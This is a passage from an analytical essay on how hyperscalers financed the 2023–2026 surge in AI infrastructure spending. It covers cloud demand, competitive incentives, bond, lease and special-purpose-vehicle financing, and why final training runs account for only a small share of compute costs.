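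AWS also spent 10 percent less in 2023, its first decline. Its revenue growth had slowed to 12 or 13 percent, which Platformonomics took as a sign that AWS had built too much. S&P Global's *AWS, Azure and Google ready to spend on AI infrastructure* (2023) reported that the finance chiefs of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet said customers were still trimming their cloud bills. Google had told investors to expect flat spending in 2023, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2023), and Meta made cuts. So the tournament team that had pointed to "serious belt-tightening" was right about the following year.

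Even a company that wanted to spend much more on AI in 2023 would have had trouble doing so, because graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, were scarce. Microsoft listed GPU availability as a risk in its annual report and rented machines from smaller cloud companies. AWS received far fewer of Nvidia's best chips than its share of the cloud market would suggest, and its surplus of older servers was little help with the new models.

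Data centers also take a long time to plan and build. Google's spending rose from quarter to quarter during 2023 but didn't speed up substantially until more than a year after ChatGPT's release. The rise came later still in the American economy as a whole. Business spending on computers, telecommunications equipment and data center buildings averaged a steady 1.3 percent of GDP from 2009 to 2024, then reached 2.5 percent by the third quarter of 2026, according to *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026).

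Despite the dip, the companies increased their spending in the order one would expect if ChatGPT caused the surge. Microsoft, the one hyperscaler with a close partnership with OpenAI, increased its capital expenditure by 45 percent in 2023. The others followed in 2024, once they had chips, sites and new budgets.

The jump in 2024 was more than a recovery from Amazon's cuts. AWS accounted for $28.5 billion of Amazon's $30.2 billion increase that year, so very little of the increase went to warehouses. AWS needed only about $3 billion of its increase to return to its 2022 level of spending.

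ChatGPT's release explains why the surge began better than why it grew so large. Of the $623 billion increase in yearly spending between 2023 and 2026, only $87 billion, or 14 percent, had come by the end of 2024. When the largest increases came, the companies were responding to AI sales and signed contracts as well as to the shock of ChatGPT's popularity.

### Microsoft's investment in OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, it announced a much larger investment, which press reports put at $10 billion. OpenAI ran its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

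This arrangement let a small company use a very large company's balance sheet. OpenAI's sales could not have paid for billions of dollars' worth of machines, so Microsoft bought them and recorded them as its own assets. OpenAI then paid to use them, at first mostly with investors' money, including Microsoft's, and later increasingly with customers' money. If OpenAI had failed, Microsoft would have lost its investment but could still have rented the machines to others.

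How much compute OpenAI could get therefore depended on how much Microsoft was willing to build. Microsoft had spent 13 to 14 percent of its revenue on capital expenditure for years, and in 2023 the share rose by about four percentage points. Platformonomics used that rise to estimate that AI accounted for about $9 billion of that year's capital expenditure, more than 300 times OpenAI's 2022 revenue. The estimate leaves out machines Microsoft rented, because rent is a running cost.

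Microsoft did not expect to earn the money back quickly. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in the summer of 2023 that "growth from our AI services will be gradual". A forecaster who looked only at AI revenue would have had no reason to expect a 45 percent rise in capital expenditure that year.

Other cloud companies made similar arrangements. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may invest up to $15 billion more, according to *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026). Anthropic has committed to spending at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036.

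A cloud company can also decide that its partner wants too much compute. In late 2024, Microsoft slowed construction, gave up leases on several gigawatts of data centers and told investors that its spending would grow more slowly. It reversed that guidance a quarter later. At the time, Microsoft and OpenAI were renegotiating their agreement so that OpenAI could buy compute elsewhere. By September 2025, OpenAI had committed to paying Oracle $60 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's probable revenue for 2025.

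### Defending search and advertising

Google had the most to lose because it earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and people who ask a chatbot a question may not use a search engine. Its search business took in $63.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $254 billion at an annual rate. Losing a tenth of that would cost about $25 billion a year, so Alphabet could have reason to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI even if its AI products earned nothing.

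Executives rarely told investors that they were spending out of fear. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, denied having declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. In 2023 Alphabet's finance chief, Ruth Porat, said that the company would spend more "to support the opportunities we see in AI across Alphabet". But executives are unlikely to admit fear on earnings calls, which are partly meant to keep investors confident.

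Investors worry about the threat. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 12 percent in the third, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent the day after it reported those results, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

Meta also depends on advertising and has no large cloud business to help pay for its data centers. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has promised "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta says its AI assistant, Muse, is expensive to run, but expects it to become profitable once the company has cut those costs more than tenfold. People who shop through an assistant don't see the ads in Amazon's store, so Muse threatens Amazon, which blocked it in September 2026.

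### Winning cloud customers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell AI. As early as their earnings calls for late 2023, they were raising capital expenditure partly to reassure customers that they could offer enough AI computing, according to S&P Global. A customer that moves to a rival for AI may move its databases and ordinary programs too. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of AWS's other services.

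Jassy called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that AWS could reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years. AWS's sales were running at $184 billion a year, so they would need to grow by 40 percent a year to reach a trillion in five years, or 18 percent a year to reach it in ten. They had just grown by 39 percent. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026, and Jassy told investors that the company can fund this plan.

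Signed contracts made such plans easier to defend. By late 2025, customers had committed to buy $200 billion in future services from AWS and $155 billion from Google Cloud, according to S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025). Microsoft had $392 billion in commitments from business customers, some of them for ordinary software, and Oracle had $455 billion. These commitments total about $1.2 trillion, roughly equal to the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure for 2025 and 2026 combined.

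The income from the contracts must also pay for electricity and staff, so it doesn't cover the whole cost of construction. No single AI developer accounts for most of the spending. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon, for example, averages $11 billion a year, or 5 percent of Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026.

The contracts also expose the hyperscalers to the AI developers' own risk, since the hyperscalers may not collect all the contracted revenue if Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales disappoint.

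### The risk of building too little

In July 2024 a Barclays analyst asked Alphabet whether the industry might have too much capacity by the following year. Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", and added that the company could find other uses for any surplus (transcript of Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call*, 2024).

A company that believes this should build capacity it will probably not need. Suppose that a data center would lose Alphabet $1 billion if it turned out to be unnecessary, but would earn $3 billion if customers wanted it. If *p* is the chance that they will, building pays on average when

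3 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is above 25 percent. Being able to reuse the machines reduces the possible loss and so lowers this threshold further.

Pichai's claim that the infrastructure has a long useful life is truer of buildings than of chips. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it writes off over six years. The rest went to data centers, which last 7 to 40 years. AI machines lose value so quickly that buying them too early loses a company a lot of money, even if it finds another use for them.

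Investors put pressure on cloud companies both to spend more and to spend less. Buchbinder pointed out in *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* that spending too little could suggest a company lacks confidence in AI, while spending too much could lower its share price. Amazon's shares fell about 7 percent after its October 2026 results, but it kept its plan to spend $220 billion.

Growth in cloud sales and the defense of existing businesses were enough to justify these sums in public. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence on either Amazon's or Google's October 2026 call. Executives may believe more than they tell investors, and the size of the spending might suggest that they expect AI to transform the economy soon. Cotra had tied her largest forecasts to a project based on that expectation.

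### Two rivals who both build

Each company can have good reason to build even if all of them would be better off building less. Imagine two rivals that each earn $50 billion a year. Either can spend $30 billion a year on AI. If only one does, it takes customers worth $40 billion from the other. If both do, neither gains any customers, but both still pay. The table gives one company's yearly profit in billions of dollars:

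| | Rival doesn't build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds | 60 | 20 |
| Company doesn't build | 50 | 10 |

The company earns $10 billion more by building, whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both build and earn $20 billion each, although they would have earned $50 billion each if neither had built.

The example assumes that AI brings in no new business. Let *c* be the cost of building, *s* the profit that a builder takes from a rival that doesn't build, and *g* the profit each builder earns from new customers. Each company gains by building if *s* + *g* > *c*, but if both build, they are worse off only if *g* < *c*. If new customers brought each builder $35 billion of profit, each would earn $55 billion, and building would be a good investment for the whole industry.

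Heavy spending alone cannot show whether the companies are in a costly race or a growing market, because both would produce it. In early 2026 Meta announced a plan to spend about $125 billion, Alphabet followed a week later with $180 billion, and Amazon a day after that with $200 billion. Large companies prepare such budgets months ahead, so the timing of these announcements is weak evidence that they were bidding against each other. The order in which they sped up their spending after ChatGPT is better evidence that they were reacting to a rival.

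### Ordinary investment to meet demand

A simpler explanation is that customers wanted more computing power and the cloud companies built it, as they had for years. Results for the third quarter of 2026 support this. Azure's revenue grew 48 percent to $33.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Hood told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Microsoft did lower its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, but it did so because suppliers delivered capacity late.

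Amazon reports both sales and capital expenditure for AWS, which allows a rough check of whether the spending could pay off. Amazon spent $96.5 billion on AWS's infrastructure in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, AWS's sales were running about $52 billion a year higher than a year earlier, so Amazon had spent less than $2 on infrastructure for each extra dollar of yearly sales. To recover the cost within six years, AWS would have to keep about 31 cents of each extra dollar after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs, which is plausible for a cloud business.

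But the companies are also spending a much larger share of their revenue on construction than they used to. Capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft rose from an average of 12.7 percent of revenue in 2021 to 17.2 percent in 2024, according to Ramaswamy's *Big Tech’s Capex Gusher Tops Last Oil Spree*. In 2025 it reached 39 percent at Microsoft and 44 percent at Meta. AWS had usually reinvested about 35 percent of its sales, but in the third quarter of 2026 its capital expenditure of $51.1 billion exceeded its sales of $46 billion. Spending at that rate makes sense only if sales keep growing very quickly.

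Ordinary demand explains the spending in 2026 better than the spending in 2024. AWS more than doubled its capital expenditure in 2024, right after a year of slow growth in which it seemed to have too much capacity. Alphabet said in July 2024 that AI had brought its cloud business "billions" in revenue so far that year, but it spent $13 billion on capital expenditure in the second quarter alone. When the Barclays analyst suggested that the industry might soon have built too much, Pichai defended the spending mainly by citing the danger of falling behind.

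## How did borrowing raise the limit on spending?

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion, and the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*. So even operating cash flow is not a ceiling on spending, because a company has other sources of cash:

capital expenditure = operating cash flow − payments to shareholders and lenders + savings used + new debt + new shares

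It can also rent machines and buildings from another company that has borrowed to buy them.

### The shift to outside money

Until 2024 the hyperscalers paid for almost all construction with cash from their own operations. FactSet (2026) found that new debt at the five largest equaled 9 percent of their capital expenditure in fiscal 2024 and 32 percent in the twelve months to mid-2026. Many other companies borrowed too. By October 2026 companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*.

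Borrowing rose because spending grew much faster than the cash to pay for it. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted growth curves to the accounts of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle since the spring of 2023. Capital expenditure had grown about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent. At those rates, a company that spends half of its operating cash flow on capital expenditure will spend all of it a little over two years later. For the five companies together, the fitted curves cross around the third quarter of 2026, after which free cash flow is negative.

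Epoch AI called this a simple extrapolation. Starting the cash flow curve in a different quarter moved the crossing anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026. Epoch estimated that Oracle had already crossed, Amazon was crossing, and Alphabet would cross in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in 2028. Alphabet crossed earlier than estimated, with free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Moltzen.

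The companies needed outside money before they reached that point, because they also pay dividends and buy back shares. By December 2025, these payments and capital expenditure together exceeded the five companies' projected cash flow, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025*.

The shortfall will probably last several years. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), published in August, forecasts negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 at all six of the largest hyperscalers (it counts SpaceX as one), with no recovery until 2029. In July, FactSet expected Alphabet and Microsoft to keep generating positive free cash flow in fiscal 2026. Alphabet's third-quarter results support S&P's forecast. Microsoft is harder to judge because it relies more than the others on finance leases, which do not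 count as cash capital expenditure.

In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects the shortfall to peak at about $200 billion in 2027. He manages bond funds at Invesco that may hold these companies' debt, so he has an interest in the outcome. But JPMorgan forecasts reported by Fortune (2026) imply a similar gap, with capital expenditure of more than $1.1 trillion and operating cash flow of more than $900 billion in 2027.

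### Amazon's accounts for 2026

Amazon's operating cash flow was $148.5 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, and its free cash flow was $1.2 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). It was therefore already spending 99 percent of its operating cash flow on construction and equipment. Its plan for calendar 2026 is $220 billion. If operating cash flow kept growing by 20 to 30 percent a year after March, the accounts for the year look roughly like this:

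| Amazon, calendar 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow (estimate) | 170–180 |
| Capital expenditure (plan) | 220 |
| Gap | 40–50 |
| Bonds sold by late November | About 99 |

Amazon's gap for the September quarter alone was $35 billion, but the company collects much of its cash during the holiday season. By Brill's count, it sold $63 billion of bonds in dollars and about $36 billion in other currencies. That is at least twice what it needed to fill the gap. The rest can go toward repaying old debt, investing in Anthropic, and spending in 2027, which Amazon expects to be even higher.

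Oracle also raised about twice as much as its cash shortfall. Its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion in the fiscal year to May 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). FactSet reports that Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and sold $5 billion of shares.

### Bonds, shares, leases and prepayments

A bond is a loan from investors that a company must repay whether or not its data centers make money. Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in a single offering in mid-2026, and investors placed orders for two and a half times that amount. If demand for AI fails, Amazon will have to repay the bonds from its other businesses, so its shareholders will bear the loss. Bondholders will lose money only if Amazon as a whole cannot pay.

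Lenders compare a company's debt with its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. According to FactSet, rating agencies would typically downgrade the four stronger hyperscalers if their net debt (debt minus cash) rose above 1 to 1.5 times those earnings. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year, has $20 billion of net debt, and wants to keep net debt no higher than its yearly earnings. It can borrow and spend $80 billion at once. If its earnings then grow by 30 percent, it can borrow and spend another $30 billion the following year. A company with little debt can raise its spending limit a great deal in the first years of borrowing, but after that the limit depends on how fast its earnings grow.

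A company never has to repay money it raises by selling new shares, and old and new shareholders share any loss. Alphabet arranged to sell $84.75 billion of new shares in June 2026, the largest share sale by any listed company. About $45 billion was for general purposes such as AI, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. The other $40 billion mainly covers taxes on shares that Alphabet gives its employees.

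Under a lease, a developer pays for the building and the hyperscaler pays rent for years. Oracle has signed leases of 15 to 19 years that start between fiscal 2027 and 2029. FactSet puts their total at almost three times Oracle's planned capital expenditure for fiscal 2027. Oracle is building much of its capacity for OpenAI, and it must pay this rent even if OpenAI stops paying Oracle. The landlord and its lenders lose money if Oracle cannot pay.

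Some customers also pay for computing capacity before it exists, which works like an interest-free loan to the supplier. The customer risks getting the capacity late or no longer needing it.

### Separate companies that borrow against rent

A hyperscaler or AI developer can also rent a data center or a set of machines from a new company created to own them, called a *special purpose vehicle*. The vehicle borrows most of the purchase price and repays its lenders from the rent. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, warns that such arrangements can put heavy debt on the buildings even when the hyperscaler appears to owe little. In an earlier draft, he estimated that loans often cover 70 to 80 percent of the cost, so each dollar from the owners pays for $3.30 to $5 of construction.

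Meta used this method for Hyperion, a two-gigawatt data center campus in Louisiana that costs about $30 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how Meta owned the whole project, then sold 80 percent of it. The investment firm Blue Owl was the main partner, and the project raised $27 billion through bonds, according to PREA Quarterly (2026). Meta pays rent and has guaranteed part of the campus's value at the end of the lease, so if it leaves and the buildings are worth too little, it must make up some of the difference. Much of the risk stays with Meta. However, *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers payment "not probable".

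Anthropic could not have borrowed such sums cheaply on its own. In November 2025, when its yearly revenue was running below $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan. Investors committed $34.5 billion of it to a vehicle that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The debt has three parts:

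| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Suppose Anthropic defaulted while the vehicle owed the full $34.5 billion, and the machines then sold for $15 billion. That money would go to the senior investors, who would still be owed $15 billion. Broadcom, which profits from making the chips, would pay them that $15 billion, and the junior investors would lose their $4.5 billion. If the machines sold for nothing, Broadcom would pay its reported limit of $29 billion and the senior investors would lose the remaining $1 billion.

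The other $15.2 billion pays for data centers at five sites. The cloud company Fluidstack rents them and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Epoch AI concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading developers' compute. The deals support that conclusion for developers backed by a rich supplier. They are weaker evidence of what lenders would do without such backing, since only $4.5 billion of the chip loans lacked it.

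### Commitments of more than $3 trillion

Leases that have not started, purchase contracts and guarantees mostly don't appear as debt in a company's accounts. The Federal Reserve estimated in November 2026 that they exceed $3 trillion at Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Michael Barr, one of its governors, expected the debt that does appear in their accounts to pass $800 billion by the end of the year. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the larger figure from the companies' filings:

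| Commitment, mid-2026 | Trillions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Leases that have not started | 1.14 |
| Purchase and supply contracts | 1.93 |
| Guarantees for other companies | 0.115 |
| Total | 3.18 |

The $3 trillion total overstates borrowing. Some payments fall due decades from now, and companies pay on guarantees only if someone else defaults. The total also includes ordinary business costs, such as Alphabet's contracts for energy and content. It probably counts some machines twice, once when a hyperscaler orders them from Nvidia and again when Nvidia orders the parts.

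Large companies' commitments to pay help raise money because developers and suppliers can borrow against them. They also make spending harder to cut. Guarantees are growing quickly. In August 2026, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a single campus in Ohio, nearly as much as all the guarantees in the mid-2026 total.

### What a forecaster could have allowed for

All of these methods were already in use by 2018. Airlines had long leased aircraft from companies that borrowed to buy them, and developers had financed power stations with loans against future income. Alphabet's large reserves and low debt in 2017 also showed that it could borrow heavily.

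Cotra allowed for borrowing, but her range of $100 billion to $500 billion was for a project that could produce transformative AI. Amazon sold about $100 billion of bonds in 2026 alone to expand an ordinary cloud business.

A forecast of how much companies could spend would have been more accurate if it had included debt. But by Carey's formula, adding $500 billion to Alphabet's 2017 reserves and operating cash flow would have extended the 2012–2018 compute trend by only nine to eleven months.

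It was much harder to predict how much companies would want to borrow. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a forecast that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure would reach $632 billion in 2029, far below their operating cash flow of $1.1 trillion. They are on course to spend more than $632 billion in 2026, three years earlier than forecast. Financial analysts with full access to the companies' accounts therefore did not foresee the need for large-scale borrowing less than a year before it arose.

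### Railroads and telecommunications

Earlier construction booms also relied on outside money. American railroad investment averaged about 2.4 percent of GDP from 1865 to 1890, and telecommunications investment about 0.8 percent from 1996 to 2003, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft. He now projects an average of 3.6 percent for AI data centers and their power supply from 2025 to 2032, assuming developers finish most of what they have planned.

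Both booms ended in heavy losses for investors. Dozens of American railroads went bankrupt after the financial panic of 1873. The telephone and internet company WorldCom failed in 2002 with about $41 billion of debt. The tracks and cables survived, and new owners could run them without earning back the full cost of building them.

The hyperscalers are safer borrowers than most of those companies were because they have large profits from other businesses. According to Brill, their debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, and their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve noted strong cash flow had limited their need for debt, at least until 2026.

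But their assets lose value much faster than tracks or cables. FactSet expects computing equipment to make up about 60 percent of capital expenditure in 2026, up from 43 percent in 2022. Lenders who took over a failed data center after five years might own a useful building full of outdated chips. So far, rental and resale prices for chips three to six years old have held up well, but FactSet attributes this partly to the current shortage, which would disappear if demand fell.

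### What could make lenders stop

The most obvious danger is that AI sales disappoint, since so many of the loans depend on rent from a few customers, most importantly Anthropic and OpenAI. If either missed its payments, lenders would have to reconsider every data center with a similar tenant, and they might find it hard to tell who was in trouble. Life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders hold much of the riskier debt, and Barr warned that hidden risks can make investors sell faster when confidence falls.

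A rating cut to below investment grade can also shut a company out of part of the bond market, because many funds buy only investment-grade bonds. In July 2026, S&P lowered Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, citing its rising capital expenditure, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. FactSet considers downgrades of the other four unlikely in the near future.

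Lenders already charge some companies much higher interest than others. On bonds issued in the autumn of 2026, Microsoft pays 6.15 percent, while Meta pays 7.35 percent and Oracle 8.65 percent on bonds due in 2046. Investors can also buy insurance against a default. At the end of November, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt for five years cost about $1 million upfront and $100,000 a year, according to Moltzen. The same cover for CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI machines, cost $2.3 million upfront and $500,000 a year, a five-year total of nearly half the insured sum.

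Lenders have also tightened their terms. Brill reports that they want faster repayment, stronger leases, more collateral, and finished buildings rather than construction sites. Even so, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle borrowed $50 billion plus €15 billion between 29 October and 5 November. Across the market, investment-grade companies still paid less than one percentage point more than the US government to borrow.

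## How did machines bought for other uses pay for training runs?

A training run uses a cluster of machines for a few months, but the machines last for years. Companies use them the rest of the time to serve customers, run experiments and do later training runs, so a single run accounts for only a small part of what the machines cost to buy, about 5 percent for GPT-4. This is why spending on data centers could rise by hundreds of billions of dollars while no known run came near Carey's ceiling of $20 billion.

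### The cost of GPT-4's share of its cluster

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the whole GPT-4 cluster cost $800 million, and the prices they collected are enough to retrace that estimate. An Nvidia A100 chip sold for $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server brought the cost per chip to about $25,000, and the network connecting the servers brought it to nearly $31,000. At that price, $800 million buys about 26,000 chips.

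When training began, probably in the spring of 2022, the A100 had been on sale for two years. At Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate of 28 percent a year, the cluster was by then worth about $420 million and lost $33 million of that value over a 90-day run. Adding electricity, which averages 9 percent of a run's cost, brings the total to about $36 million, close to their estimate of $40 million.

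The paper may assume that the cluster loses value too quickly. Its own price list has the A100 at $12,500 in 2022, only a sixth below the price two years earlier. If the whole cluster had kept its value that well, 90 days of use would have cost about $53 million before electricity.

An accountant would use a simpler method and spread the acquisition cost evenly over the machines' useful life:

run cost = acquisition cost × length of run ÷ (useful life × share of time in use) + electricity

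The table compares the methods for a 90-day run on the $800 million cluster, leaving out electricity and assuming that the machines are always busy, except in the last row:

| How the acquisition cost is divided | Cost of the run | Share of acquisition cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over six years | $33 million | 4% |
| Evenly over four years | $49 million | 6% |
| By loss of value, starting two years after the chip's release | $33 million | 4% |
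| By loss of value, starting with new machines | $64 million | 8% |
| Nobody else ever uses the machines | $800 million | 100% |

The choice of method changes the result by a factor of two, while having no other use for the machines changes it by a factor of 12 to 24. Partly idle machines are an intermediate case. If the machines last six years but are idle half the time, the run's share of their cost is $66 million instead of $33 million.

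A developer that rents its machines benefits from the same sharing, because the cloud company can rent them to someone else afterwards. OpenAI, for example, owned almost no AI machines in 2024. A long contract moves the risk of idle time back to the developer, which has to pay rent even when it has no work for the machines. Companies that build data centers for their own training can also rent out capacity. SpaceX, which owns xAI, now rents some of its data center capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

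### What OpenAI and Carey wrote in 2018

In the blog post that started the debate, OpenAI had already pointed out that companies spent most of their neural-network compute on inference, so they could use inference chips for training or afford to buy much larger fleets than training alone would justify. OpenAI thought the largest training runs of the time used hardware bought for less than $10 million, and added that the cost was "much lower" once spread over the hardware's life.

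A company can make a training run larger by borrowing chips from its other uses or by buying more chips because customers will pay to use them. If it uses a fifth of its chips for training, borrowing the rest makes one run five times larger. That equals only eight months of growth on the 2012–2018 compute trend, and the company can do it only once. Buying more chips can keep making runs larger as long as the number of paying customers keeps growing.

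OpenAI made its argument conditional on there being enough economic incentive, and didn't predict that there would be. It did say that absolute limits were far away, since the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds. The five hyperscalers' spending on AI in 2026 is roughly $500 billion, about half of that.

Carey also knew that projects shared hardware, but in his footnote on AlphaGo Zero's cost he allowed little for the other DeepMind projects that used the same $35 million of hardware. His estimate of $10 million to $30 million equals 29 to 86 percent of the hardware's price, even though it includes electricity. At 8 percent of that price for three months' use, the run would have cost $2.8 million, close to the $3 million he calculated for the final run from Google's rental prices.

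Cottier and colleagues estimate that the run cost even less, $600,000, although they consider their estimates for Google's chips accurate only within a factor of five. Starting from that figure would still have moved the end of Carey's trend by only 17 to 20 months.

More importantly, Carey's footnote covered sharing the machines only among research projects at the same company, which all drew on the same budget. OpenAI was thinking of sharing them with products. If machines spend most of their working life serving customers, a company's research budget no longer limits how many it can buy.

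### How developers divide their compute

By 2024, the final training runs for released models used only a small part of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI started from documents OpenAI had shown investors, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, doubled the research figure to $2 billion and added the $3 billion for training, for a research and development (R&D) total of $5 billion.

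It then estimated the cost of each final run from what was known about the model. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 90 to 165 days of training, and rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Its estimates for all the final runs totaled roughly $500 million, a tenth of spending on R&D compute and about 7 percent of OpenAI's total compute spending that year. If the research figure did not need doubling, the final runs' share of R&D compute spending would rise only to 12 percent.

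Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Because they also publish most of their models, outsiders can estimate what the final runs cost, as Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, did:

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Final runs, share of R&D compute | Final runs, implied cost |
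|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a guess about its video models. Without their final runs, the share is about 12 percent, which somewhat understates the true figure because the R&D total still includes research on the video models. All three figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because experiments involve more waiting, failed jobs and debugging.

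The rest of R&D compute goes to smaller trial runs, artificial training data, and models that the developer never releases. Cottier and colleagues had found a smaller gap for earlier models. They estimated that the hardware for developing GPT-4, including experiments, cost about $90 million, a little over twice the cost of the final run. Part of the difference arises because a year's R&D budget includes research that belongs to no particular model. But OpenAI was also running many more experiments in 2024 than it could have paid for in 2022.

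Inference then caught up with R&D. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, and that its planned $50 billion for 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies it spent about $8 billion on each in 2025. In one year, R&D compute grew by about 60 percent, while inference grew more than fourfold.

The same change is visible in the number of machines. Epoch AI measures fleets in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. OpenAI had about 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Training GPT-4.5 in mid-2024 probably took between a fifth and a half of its fleet. The same run would have taken 2 to 6 percent of the fleet at the end of 2025.

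### Why a developer would balance training and inference

A developer can often reach the same quality in two ways. It can train a large model briefly, or train a smaller one for longer. The smaller model costs more to train but less to run, because each answer requires fewer operations. Suppose that doubling the training cost *T* always halves the inference cost *I*. For a given quality and a given number of customers, the product of the two is then fixed, and the developer wants the smallest sum:

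minimize *T* + *I*, where *T* × *I* = *k*

The sum is smallest when the two costs are equal. If *k* is 16, with costs in billions of dollars, spending $2 billion on training and $8 billion on inference totals $10 billion. Spending $4 billion on each gives the same quality for $8 billion.

More customers make more training worthwhile. If they ask four times as many questions, *k* quadruples, and the best choice is to double both costs. A developer with a large business can therefore justify a more expensive training run than a research lab can, even if the resulting model is no better, because the developer saves money on each of billions of answers.

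Developers can also make the opposite trade, using more inference to get results that would otherwise take a larger model. Reasoning models do this by working through a problem at length before answering. Neither trade is exactly one-for-one, and a model can shrink only so far before more training stops helping.

OpenAI split its compute evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, which fits this simple model but only weakly supports it. In 2024, R&D used more than twice as much compute as inference, and most of that R&D compute went to experiments, which the model leaves out. The shift toward inference may just reflect how quickly customers arrived.

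### Most Claude models of 2026 used under 10^26 FLOP

The best recent evidence on the size of training runs comes from Anthropic. In December 2026, Kaplan published the company's figures on how well its models predict text, in reply to similar figures from OpenAI. He wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). In many cases they used considerably less. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

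An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve a third of that. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would then need about 39,000 H100s, or 3 percent of the 1.19 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Renting them at a typical $2 per chip per hour would cost about $170 million.

This estimate may be too low, because reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its results, uses chips much less efficiently. If half of the operations were reinforcement learning and ran at only a tenth of the chips' top speed, the cost would be about $370 million. Even that is less than 4 percent of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026, which You found was nearly $10 billion.

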